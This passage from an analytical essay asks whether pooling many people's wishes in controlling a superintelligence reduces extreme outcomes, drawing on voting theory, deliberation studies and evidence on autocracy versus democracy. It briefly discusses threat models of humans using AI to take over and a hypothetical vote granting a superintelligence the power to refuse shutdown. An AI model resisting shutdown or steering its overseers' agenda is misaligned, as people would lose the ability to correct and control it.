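Herd's proposal to average people's desires raises a different problem, because people who know exactly what they want can gain by misreporting it. Suppose five people are deciding how much of the economy a superintelligence should run, on a scale where their ideal points are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If everyone is honest, the average is 5.2. The person at 9 can report 28 instead, which raises the average to 9. The person at 2 can then report −33, which lowers it to 2, and the person at 9 can report 63 to bring it back to 9. Without limits on what people may report, the reports never stabilize.

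This undermines the damping claim, which relied on each person having little influence over the result. Under averaging, if everyone else is honest, a single fanatic can move the result anywhere by exaggerating.

Limiting the scale keeps reports from growing without end, but people still exaggerate. If reports must lie between 0 and 10, the people at 2 and 4 report 0, those at 6 and 9 report 10, and the person at 5 can honestly report 5. The average is 5, and nobody can do better by changing their report. If the scale runs from −10 to 10, the same five people end up with an average of 4. So whoever chooses the ends of the scale affects the decision, even if nobody wants an outcome near either end.

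People cannot bring the median closer to their own position by exaggerating. With honest reports, the median is 5. If the person at 9 reports 28, or any higher number, it is still 5. Reporting a number below 5 could only move the median further from 9. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the people below 5, and the person at 5 already has the ideal outcome. No one can therefore do better than reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

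Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how far this idea extends. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose a rule uses only people's reported ideal points, treats everyone alike, never rewards lying, and never picks an outcome when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. Then it must add *n* − 1 fixed points to the *n* reports and take the median of them all.

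The choice of fixed points can make the rule more cautious. With two fixed points at 0 and two at 10, the five people above get their ordinary median, 5. With three at 0 and one at 10, they get 4, because the superintelligence now runs only as much of the economy as at least four of the five would accept. With all four at 0, the most reluctant person sets the limit at 2. An electorate could therefore favor restraint without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

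Moulin's result applies to choices along one line. If a decision has several independent dimensions, people can still take the median on each one separately. But how much safety testing someone wants may depend on how fast the superintelligence is allowed to act, and that person may then gain by misreporting one wish to adjust for the others. Border and Jordan studied rules that choose any point everyone agrees is ideal, a much weaker requirement than Moulin's. They showed that once such links are possible, the only rules of this kind that are immune to lying are dictatorial.

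The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to any rule that turns people's rankings into one winner without using chance, allows at least three possible winners, and accepts any ranking. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their favourite or someone can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose 40 people rank three plans A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, A, C, and the last 25 rank them C, B, A. Under plurality rule, A wins with 40 votes, but if the last 25 vote for B, their second choice, B wins with 60. With only two plans, majority rule gives people who know what they want no reason to lie. (Grace did vote against her belief, but she was unsure which option she would prefer if she knew the facts.) The theorem doesn't say how often someone can gain by lying. Voters usually need to know a good deal about everyone else's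 wishes to find a useful lie, and a superintelligence that advised them privately might be able to supply that knowledge.

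## Does pooling many people's wishes make extreme outcomes rarer?

One fanatic can greatly shift an average by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't help in a yes-or-no vote. The case that pooling makes extreme outcomes rarer is therefore strongest when people vote, terrible wishes are rare, and people's wishes are statistically independent.

### A majority of nine

Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, meaning that they would use a superintelligence to make others suffer. If a lottery picks a single controller, the chance of a malevolent one is 1%. If it picks nine people who decide by majority, at least five of them have to be malevolent. The chance of exactly five is

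126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012

and the chance of six or more adds almost nothing. A malevolent majority therefore comes up about once in 80 million draws. Even three people would reduce the risk to about 1 in 3,400.

Now add a 5% chance that all the controllers come from one faction, such as the inner circle of a violent movement, in which 60% of members are malevolent. The chance that a single controller is malevolent becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 3.95%. For larger groups, nearly all the risk comes from the faction:

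| Controllers | Always from the whole population | With a 5% chance of the faction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.95% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 3.7% |
| Huge group | 0% | 5% |

The faction makes a single ruler about four times as dangerous and a committee of nine about three million times as dangerous. A huge group becomes more dangerous than one person, because a single member of the faction has a 40% chance of being harmless, while a large sample of the faction is sure to have a malevolent majority. Adding people doesn't remove a tendency they share, just as it doesn't remove correlated errors. If only 40% of the faction were malevolent, the risk would be 2.95% for one controller, 1.3% for nine and practically zero for a huge group.

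Malevolent people probably cluster. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, they often lead fanatical movements, and such movements may also attract people with these traits. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning, so their followers might keep the same wishes however long they had to think. The essay also mentions a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't already exist. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from creating a hell. But if 22% of a population did want one, a majority of nine people drawn independently would want it about 3% of the time. The 1% figure may therefore be too low for cruelty that people regard as justice.

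### Who ends up in control

A lottery is also an optimistic model of how anyone would come to control a superintelligence. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a person using AI to take over the world with an AI system taking over by itself. He argues that we should judge the kind of person who would seize power, not the average person. Kindness varies enormously between people, and he expects the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) to be more common among those prepared to seize power.

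Davidson gives no numbers, but the size of the effect is easy to explore. If a share *m* of people are malevolent, and they are *k* times as likely as others to gain control, the malevolent share of those who gain control is

*km* / (*km* + 1 − *m*)

If 1% of people are malevolent and they are 20 times as likely as others to gain control, about 17% of those who gain control are malevolent. A committee of nine drawn independently from that group has a malevolent majority about 0.9% of the time, compared with about once in 80 million draws from the whole population. If malevolent people are more than 99 times as likely to gain control, they make up most of those who do, and a larger committee is more likely than a smaller one to have a malevolent majority.

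Selection may be less harmful than this suggests. Davidson concedes, much as Herd argues, that secure power and abundance would remove many of a ruler's reasons to hurt others, leaving sadism and revenge. He also thinks that whether someone decides to seize power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on their long-term goals, so the person who takes over could be a ruthless idealist.

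An electorate mostly avoids this problem because people don't get the vote by wanting power. A single ruler picked by lottery would avoid it too, so the benefit comes from having a better controller on average. It would exist even if pooling did nothing to reduce the spread of outcomes.

### Lower variance and a better average

Suppose a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of producing a future worth −1,000, a 1% chance of producing one worth +1,000, and a 98% chance of producing one worth 10. The average is 9.8. Nine independent people deciding by majority would almost always produce the future worth 10, so pooling would remove nearly all the variance but barely change the average.

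The result changes with different numbers. If the worst future is worth −10,000, a random ruler averages −80.2, and pooling is a great improvement. If the best future is worth +10,000, a random ruler averages 99.8, and pooling loses about nine tenths of that. So even if pooling prevented every extreme outcome, it would raise the average only if the worst rulers would do more harm than the best would do good.

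The decision rule also matters. If the nine people each directed a ninth of the resources instead of voting, and the value of the nine parts added up, the average would stay at 9.8 and the variance would fall to a ninth of its original value. Dividing the resources gives every minority a small share, including small minorities whose wishes a vote would discard.

### Forethought's model of moral diversity

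Forethought uses a model with divided resources to ask how many people should hold power after an explosion in AI capabilities, if the aim is a nearly ideal future. It assumes that there is a correct moral view (the one the article's author would endorse on reflection) and that by this view twice the resources can do twice the good. The model has three kinds of powerholder:

- "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. The model treats this as the correct goal.
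- "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- "Easygoers" want a pleasant future close to home and care little about distant galaxies.

When space goes to auction, the easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbourhood. Everything further away stays cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide it. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

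*B* / (*R* + *B*)

Suppose each powerholder is a bodhisattva with probability *p* and a rival with probability *q*, independently of the others. Anyone who competes for the distant galaxies is then a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so this is also the expected fraction of value, provided somebody competes. In a small group, quite possibly nobody does, and the model counts that future as worth nothing. With *N* powerholders, the expected fraction is therefore

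*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom, acting alone, would reduce the total value to zero, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability *d*, the expression in square brackets becomes (1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. Its last column adds one destroyer in every 100,000, which is within Forethought's range of guesses.

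| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

Without destroyers, the expected value levels off at *p*/(*p* + *q*), here 50%, and adding more people after that only reduces the variance. The bodhisattvas' share typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points with 100,000 powerholders, and by about 3.5 with a million. With destroyers at this rate, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000.

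Below the plateau, larger groups help because they are more likely to include a rare and unusually good person, not because of damping. They therefore make one kind of extreme more common.

Where the plateau begins depends on guesses about how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought supposes that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. If rivals are roughly as common, the expected value rises with the logarithm of the number of powerholders up to about 100,000 or a million.

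Two further arguments support similar numbers. People who disagree about most things may still share a weak wish for some common good. If each person values resources spent on it a thousandth as much as resources spent on their own projects, a deal in which everyone contributes benefits everyone once more than 1,000 people join. If the shared wish is weaker, the deal could require up to a million people. Diversity might also improve how powerholders think about their values. Most of that benefit would come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100, because a single ruler may hear only from flatterers. Adding more people, up to about 10,000, could still help by including champions of rare moral ideas.

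Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of people is between 10,000 and a million. It adds that considerations outside the model, such as fairness and the tendency of worse people to seize power, probably favour a higher number.

The estimate assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living humans do. Forethought admits that real powerholders would usually be much more alike, especially in a small group that seized power together, such as employees of one AI company. If 10,000 powerholders formed 100 groups, with identical values within each group, the expected value would fall from 43% to 1%, the same as for 100 independent people.

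The model also differs from collective control because each powerholder directs a separate share. If a million people voted on everything a single superintelligence did, a lone destroyer would lose every vote, which removes the main drawback of having many powerholders. But the hundred or so bodhisattvas among them would also lose every vote, unless they could persuade or trade with the others. Forethought's argument for having many powerholders therefore applies only to decision rules that give small minorities some influence.

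### Choices with no middle

Pooling people's wishes can't produce a compromise when none of the options is one. Suppose 55% of people want a superintelligence to make some irreversible change to human biology, and 45% are horrified by the idea. A ruler picked at random has a 55% chance of making the change, while a large electorate almost always makes it. If support were 45%, the electorate would almost never make it. Pooling makes the result more predictable in both cases, but whether the result is extreme depends on what most people want.

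Separate votes can also produce a combined result that nobody wanted. In an example adapted from the voting theorists Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker, 13 people vote on whether to give a superintelligence three new powers: to improve itself without limit, to run the armed forces, and to refuse to shut down. One person wants to grant none of them. Three want to grant exactly one, each a different one. The other nine want to grant exactly two, with three favouring each possible pair. Every power gets 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 votes out of 13, so the system receives all three, although no voter wanted it to have all three.

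### Cycles and control of the agenda

When people vote on a position along a single line, majority rule favours the median. With more than one dimension, usually no position beats every other. Suppose three groups, each a third of the electorate, are dividing 100 units of what a superintelligence produces. Each group votes for any proposal that gives it more than it currently has.

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Groups in favour |
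|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| 1 | 49 | 51 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
| 3 | 98 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | B and C |

Three majority votes take this society from near equality to one group owning 98% of everything. A fourth wastes 96 units and leaves every group worse off than at the start. Everyone would then vote to return to the starting point, completing a cycle. Whoever controls the agenda decides where the cycle stops, and therefore the result.

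The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is normal when policies vary in two or more dimensions and voters prefer policies closer to their ideal point. Unless the ideal points are arranged in a very special way, some chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. McKelvey concluded that someone who sets the agenda can generally reach virtually any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

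Cycles seem to be rare in ordinary elections. Only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests constructed from real ranked ballots contained one. This is reassuring for a choice between a few fixed candidates, but less so when someone can search for proposals that create a cycle.

McKelvey's result assumes that voters don't look ahead. Group B would hardly have supported proposal 1 if it had foreseen proposal 2. But foresight protects voters less than one might expect. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, W, X, Y and Z. The status quo is Z, and the agenda setter's ranking is W, X, Y, Z. Three voters rank the policies like this:

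- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three prefer Z to W. The setter may make one proposal in each of three rounds, and the policy that survives the last round takes effect. By majority, Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X. We can work backwards:

1. In the last round, the setter proposes the most attractive option that can win. If the current policy is Z, the result is Y. If it is Y, the result is X, and if it is X, the result is W.
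2. Suppose Z is still the current policy in the second round, and the setter proposes Y. Rejecting Y leads to Y anyway in the last round, while accepting it leads to X. A majority prefers X, so Y passes. By the same reasoning, if Y is already the current policy, the final result is W.
3. In the first round, the setter proposes Y. Voters can see that accepting it leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept.

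The voters give the setter W even though they all understood everything and would rather have kept Z. They could never have kept Z, because the setter could always make another proposal.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of voting, an agenda setter always gets their favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary in three or more dimensions. It also holds when people are dividing resources, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. The result requires a deadline, because in earlier models a setter has much less power when people can expect the question to be reopened indefinitely. A superintelligence that drafted the proposals its controllers vote on would be an ideal agenda setter, since it might know every voter's preferences in detail.

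There is a good reply to the more alarming readings of McKelvey's theorem. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the theorem doesn't tell us how many votes a manipulator would need. They picture policies as points on a map and draw every line that has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is called the yolk, and it marks the centre of opinion. If the yolk has radius *r*, and the current policy is at distance *d* from its centre, then *k* successive votes can't move policy further from the centre than

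*d* + 2*kr*

A manipulator needs at least five successive votes to move policy 10 units from the centre if the yolk's radius is 1, and at least 50 if it is 0.1. Moving policy back toward the centre never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to stay the same size or shrink as more people vote, so here a larger electorate does make extreme outcomes harder to reach.

Procedural rules strengthen the effect. If the yolk has radius 1 and each proposal must be within 6 units of the current policy, a single vote that starts 10 units from the yolk's center can add at most about 0.6 to that distance, instead of 2. Parliaments following British or American procedure normally vote on the status quo last, so the winner has to beat it directly. In the example of the three groups, this rule would have stopped proposals 3 and 4 but not proposal 2, which leaves a third of the people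 with nothing.

Feld and colleagues' argument assumes that each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies close to it. When groups divide a fortune, each wants as much as it can get, so none has an ideal point in the middle. Voting therefore pulls outcomes strongly toward the centre when people decide how cautious a superintelligence should be, but not when they decide who gets what it produces.

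### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion can also make people's wishes more extreme before anyone pools them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. This tendency of groups to move further in the direction they already favour is called group polarisation.

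This probably happens partly because people seek approval and avoid disagreement. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members can offer also support that side. Suppose five people rate a harsh policy at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and after a discussion they all rate it 8. The discussion has eliminated the spread but raised the average from 7 to 8. A secret vote beforehand would have produced a milder result.

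Discussion doesn't always make groups more extreme. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no routine or strong polarisation. If anything, the groups became slightly more moderate.

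The best-known example in the United States is "America in One Room", a gathering of more than 500 randomly selected registered voters described in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the proposals. Stanford News (2021) reported that after a weekend of discussion they had moved closer on 22 of these, and that the change was statistically significant on 19. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) presents the event as a possible remedy for polarization. But the effect may wear off. According to PolicyEd (2022), participants later returned to their old views, though they remained more likely to take part in civic life.

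James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling and is an author of all three of these papers, so evidence from elsewhere is useful, though it is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Caluwaerts and others of 80 studies, in which about as many reported more polarisation as reported less. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups decide how to divide money and found, contrary to their expectations, that deliberation moderated people's choices. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment of the same design in which 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Such choices are simpler than those about affirmative action, and people can easily compromise on them.

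Goyal and colleagues analysed two online Deliberative Polls, one with 6,342 people in 2022 and one on generative AI policy with 1,529 people in 2023. Opinions consistently converged in the control group, whose members answered the same survey twice without taking part in discussions. A study without a control group could easily mistake this for an effect of discussion. Among people who did take part in discussions, opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others. Participants with extreme views softened only slightly more than those in the control group.

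After discussion, the order of participants from strongest supporter to strongest opponent shifted more than in the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. So people were reconsidering their positions, not simply moving toward the middle or hardening. This is encouraging for the quality of their judgement, but it is little evidence that discussion reliably reduces extremes.

Group composition probably explains much of the difference between these studies' results. A board of colleagues who share an outlook resembles the groups in Boulder, while a random panel with balanced information resembles a Deliberative Poll. A national electorate could resemble either, depending on whether its members mostly talk to people who disagree with them.

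### When any one member can act

Large groups reduce extremes only if action requires the agreement of many members. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse what happens when any one member can act alone. Nobody in their model is malevolent. Everyone wants the common good, but each person estimates the value of a plan with some error. If a harmful plan looks good to each person with probability *p*, and the *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them carries it out is

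1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the plan's true value is −1, and people's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person mistakes the plan for a good one 15.9% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is already about a half. The decision rule makes an enormous difference:

| Number of people | Any one can act | A majority must agree | Everyone must agree |
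|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% | Less than 0.0001% |

When any member of a group can act alone, the group follows its highest estimate of an action's value, which becomes less accurate as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, in which a majority follows the median estimate and becomes more accurate with size. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few European rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and his optimism alone was enough to cause a national plague.

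Unanimity, the rule in the last column of the table, can also block good plans. If the plan's true value were +1 and any one of five people could veto it, somebody would wrongly block it 58% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has this power. A veto rule suits decisions where doing nothing is tolerable, but it could be disastrous if a superintelligence had to act quickly to stop a pandemic.

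People who understand the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a simple case in which plans are worth 0 on average, and both the plans' true values and people's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. Someone with sole power to act should go ahead whenever their estimate is above 0. If two people can each act alone, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four people can, each should wait for one above 1. This correction requires everyone to know how many others can act alone and to trust them to be equally careful.

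One objection is that many valuable things began with people who didn't wait for permission. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have improved history. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred to others so much that some unilateral action was needed to offset it.

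The objection is more convincing for leaks and scientific ideas than for commands to a superintelligence. Others can criticise a bad idea after someone publishes it, but they may be unable to correct an irreversible action. A constitution that requires a majority vote also gives no protection if the system in practice obeys anyone with the right password. With nine password holders who make the errors assumed in the table, the chance of a harmful action would be 79% instead of 0.7%.

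## Have governments that share power produced fewer extreme outcomes?

Nobody has controlled a superintelligence, so the nearest test of the damping claim is how countries have fared under rulers with more or less power. Most researchers have studied economic growth, because figures exist for most countries since about 1950. Growth is a narrow measure, since a country can get richer while its government murders people, but these studies test whether growth varies more when fewer people decide.

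### Why results should vary more under one boss

Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, start from the fact that people in charge choose who else will be in charge. In their model, good managers pick good managers more often than bad ones do, but both make mistakes. If a good manager appoints a good one 80% of the time and a bad manager does so 40% of the time, two thirds of managers are good in the long run, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. This share is the same whether one boss makes all the appointments or each manager picks only their own successor.

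The arrangement does affect how good and bad managers cluster. With two managers, the probabilities are:

| | Both good | One good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks their own successor | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| One boss picks both | 48% | 37% | 15% |

A single boss makes both extremes more likely. With 100 managers, the average number of good ones is about 67 either way, but the standard deviation is about 5 when the managers choose separately and 19 under one boss. As with correlated errors, the managers under one boss are not independent. The correlation in quality between any two of them is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, so the share of good managers among all 100 varies as much as it would among about six independent ones.

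*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) extends the argument to governments. A highly centralised society may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, who presided over Singapore's rise, or one like Idi Amin, who terrorised Uganda.

However, decentralisation in the model means that many separate bosses each run a part of the whole, not that many people vote on one decision. A country that elects a president who then appoints everybody else is centralised in this sense, no matter how many people vote. So the theory supports federalism and independent institutions more directly than it supports a mass vote on what one superintelligence does.

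### When a leader dies in office

It is hard to measure how much leaders affect economic growth, because a government can cause a recession but a recession can also bring down a government. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death. Some of the changes were large. In Mozambique, for example, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

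If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact the variance of the change was 31% higher. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If successive leaders are independent draws, the standard deviation of a leader's effect on growth is therefore about

√(0.31 × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

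The figure was 2.1 for autocrats alone, and Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, they found a particularly strong effect in countries without political parties and none in countries that had them.

The damping claim predicts this pattern, but it may not be robust. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, point out that only 22 of the leaders were democrats, so the analysis could have missed a real effect among them. They also report that Johnson and others repeated the analysis in 2013 with a revised version of the same growth data and found the opposite, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not.

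*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) later tried to estimate how much each leader contributed to economic growth. Of 650 leaders, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. The paper found that the underlying quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, but growth there is also much noisier, so it is hard to tell which autocrats helped or hurt it.

### The best and worst records

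*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) compared 313 political regimes that each lasted at least five years. More autocracies than democracies had very high growth, and more had very low growth. The fastest-growing fifth included 35 autocracies, more than half of the group. Some of these, such as China after 1976 and Indonesia after 1967, stayed in the top fifth when Besley and Kudamatsu subtracted each country's average growth. Life expectancy and school enrolment, adjusted for income, also varied more among autocracies.

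Other studies find the same pattern. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (2002) reports that both the best and the worst performers are more likely to be autocracies. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* finds more variation among autocracies in data going back to 1789.

Democracy may also raise average growth. According to *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a country that becomes democratic has about 20% higher income per person after 25 years than one that does not. If so, the lower spread does not come with a lower average, although a boom like China's may be less likely.

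*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies in which one person or a small elite holds power from those in which a party, army or legislature limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 1.4% a year in the first group, 2.3% in the second and 2.4% in democracies. Growth varied more in both groups of autocracies than in democracies.

After controlling for each country's circumstances, Blattman and colleagues found significantly worse outcomes under concentrated rule in only three of their seven main comparisons, because the available measures often differ in which rulers they classify as unconstrained. Still, whenever autocracies as a whole did worse than democracies, the difference came from the regimes with the most concentrated power. This is evidence for limiting a ruler's power, but the limits may come from a ruling party that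 represents a tiny part of the population.

Besley and Kudamatsu argue that autocracy works when insiders can remove a failing leader without losing power themselves. Consistent with this, successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones.

### Are democracies steadier?

Growth also fluctuates more from year to year under autocracy. As Easterly and Pennings recount, Dani Rodrik concluded in 2000 that people take a bigger gamble under autocracy than under democracy. In *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development* (2005), Mobarak likewise found that democracy reduces volatility. To separate cause from effect, Mobarak used whether a country had a Muslim majority to predict how democratic it would be. This method works only if having a Muslim majority is unrelated to stability except through democracy, which is doubtful because many Muslim-majority countries depend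 on oil.

In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) repeated the comparison for each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. After allowing for factors such as geography and legal history, they estimate that stable democracy lowers the standard deviation of annual growth by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the decade. The evidence is weaker when rich countries are excluded. When they used exposure to the medieval Church to predict which countries became democratic, the effect in this smaller sample was clearly different from zero only in the 1980s and 1990s.

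Their classification probably also favours democracy. A decade is classed as democratic only if the country was a democracy throughout, so if a coup overthrows an elected government, the turmoil counts against non-democracy.

Recessions also seem to be worse under autocracy. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (Imam and Temple, 2024) found that severe falls in output were more likely to deepen under autocratic governments in 123 developing countries between 1971 and 2016. *Democracy versus dictatorship?* (Sen, Pritchett and colleagues, 2016) found that autocracies with ruling parties outperformed democracies when growth was accelerating, but did not limit the decline when growth slowed.

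Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, doubts that autocratic leaders explain much of the greater variance of growth in autocracies. Growth varies far more within a single leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. Autocracies also tend to be poorer, fight more wars, depend more on commodity exports and keep worse statistics. When Easterly controlled for such factors, autocracy no longer had a robust effect on the variance of growth.

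Some of the figures may also be false. Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. If autocracies inflated every growth rate by that much, a true standard deviation of 4 percentage points would appear as 5.4, which could account for much of the gap. But if they mainly hid their worst years, their growth would look steadier than it was. Blattman and colleagues did a similar check and found no consistent sign that the most concentrated regimes under-report their output, so their lower growth is probably not an accounting error.

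### Famine

The disasters people fear from a superintelligence are more like famines than recessions. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because a free press reports hunger early and a government that faces elections can't ignore it. India has not had a famine as large as those under colonial rule since independence in 1947. In China, roughly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, while officials reported false harvest figures and nobody could safely criticise the government's policy.

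Sudan and Niger are apparent counterexamples to Sen's claim. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when a famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south, and Niger had one during its 2005 food crisis. Sen's defenders can reply that a government at war with part of its population, as Sudan's was, is not a functioning democracy. That is reasonable, but they have to define "functioning democracy" before looking at the cases. If a famine itself proves that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could count against the claim.

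Elections mainly protect the people who can vote in them. In 1943 a famine killed two to three million people in Bengal. Britain ruled Bengal and was a democracy, but Bengalis had no vote in British elections. If one country's electorate controlled a superintelligence, most of the world would likewise have no vote on how it was used.

Elections also do less about harms that voters are used to. Indian democracy seems to have prevented a famine like China's while tolerating a high ordinary death rate. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that this rate was higher than China's by about 5 per 1,000 people a year. In a population of 780 million, that meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years more people died this way in India than had died in China's famine.

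### Disasters that voters chose

Large electorates have sometimes voted for policies that ended in disaster. In 415 BC the citizens of Athens voted to invade Sicily and lost almost the entire force. According to the historian Thucydides, most of them had no idea how large the island was, and people with doubts kept quiet for fear of seeming unpatriotic. The vote therefore did not meet the jury theorems' assumptions of competence, independence and sincere voting.

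In 1861 the voters of Texas approved secession from the United States by about three to one. The state then joined a war in defence of slavery that killed more than 600,000 people. About 30% of Texans were enslaved and could not vote, so the vote pooled only the wishes of slaveholders and their neighbours.

The rise of the Nazis is a less clear example, because a large minority of voters and a small elite share the blame. The Nazis became the largest party in the German parliament in July 1932 with 37% of the vote, but they never won a majority in a free election. Hitler became chancellor because a few conservative politicians, who expected to control him, persuaded the president to appoint him.

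These cases show that majorities can choose catastrophe. They can't establish whether majorities do so less often than single rulers, because nobody has a complete list of the disasters each avoided.

### Voting and everything that comes with it

None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling people's wishes. Countries with competitive elections usually also have independent courts, a free press and a legislature, and many have strong regional governments. Any of these can stop a bad policy, even one that most voters want. Jones and Olken note that democracies differ from autocracies in how they limit and select leaders and how easily they remove them, and that these differences are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Imam and Temple (2025), in *State Capacity and Growth Regimes*, found that competent administration also helps limit collapses in output, though sometimes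 less strikingly than democracy does.

Voters in modern democracies also rarely decide policies themselves. They choose representatives, who bargain with one another under rules that courts enforce. If an electorate gave direct orders to a superintelligence, it would vote without these other institutions, and the good record of democracies might owe more to them than to voting.

The finding that rulers seem to matter more when they face fewer constraints would carry over best to superintelligence. The sole controller of an obedient superintelligence would have even fewer constraints than the autocrats in Jones and Olken's data. The poor economic record of dictators is weaker evidence. Blattman and colleagues list several possible reasons for it, including investors who fear that the ruler will seize their property, subordinates who hide bad news, and rulers who prefer loyal officials to competent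 ones. An honest superintelligence could solve the last two problems and might not need private investors, much as Herd argues, but it would not make a cruel ruler kinder.

### The chance to correct a mistake

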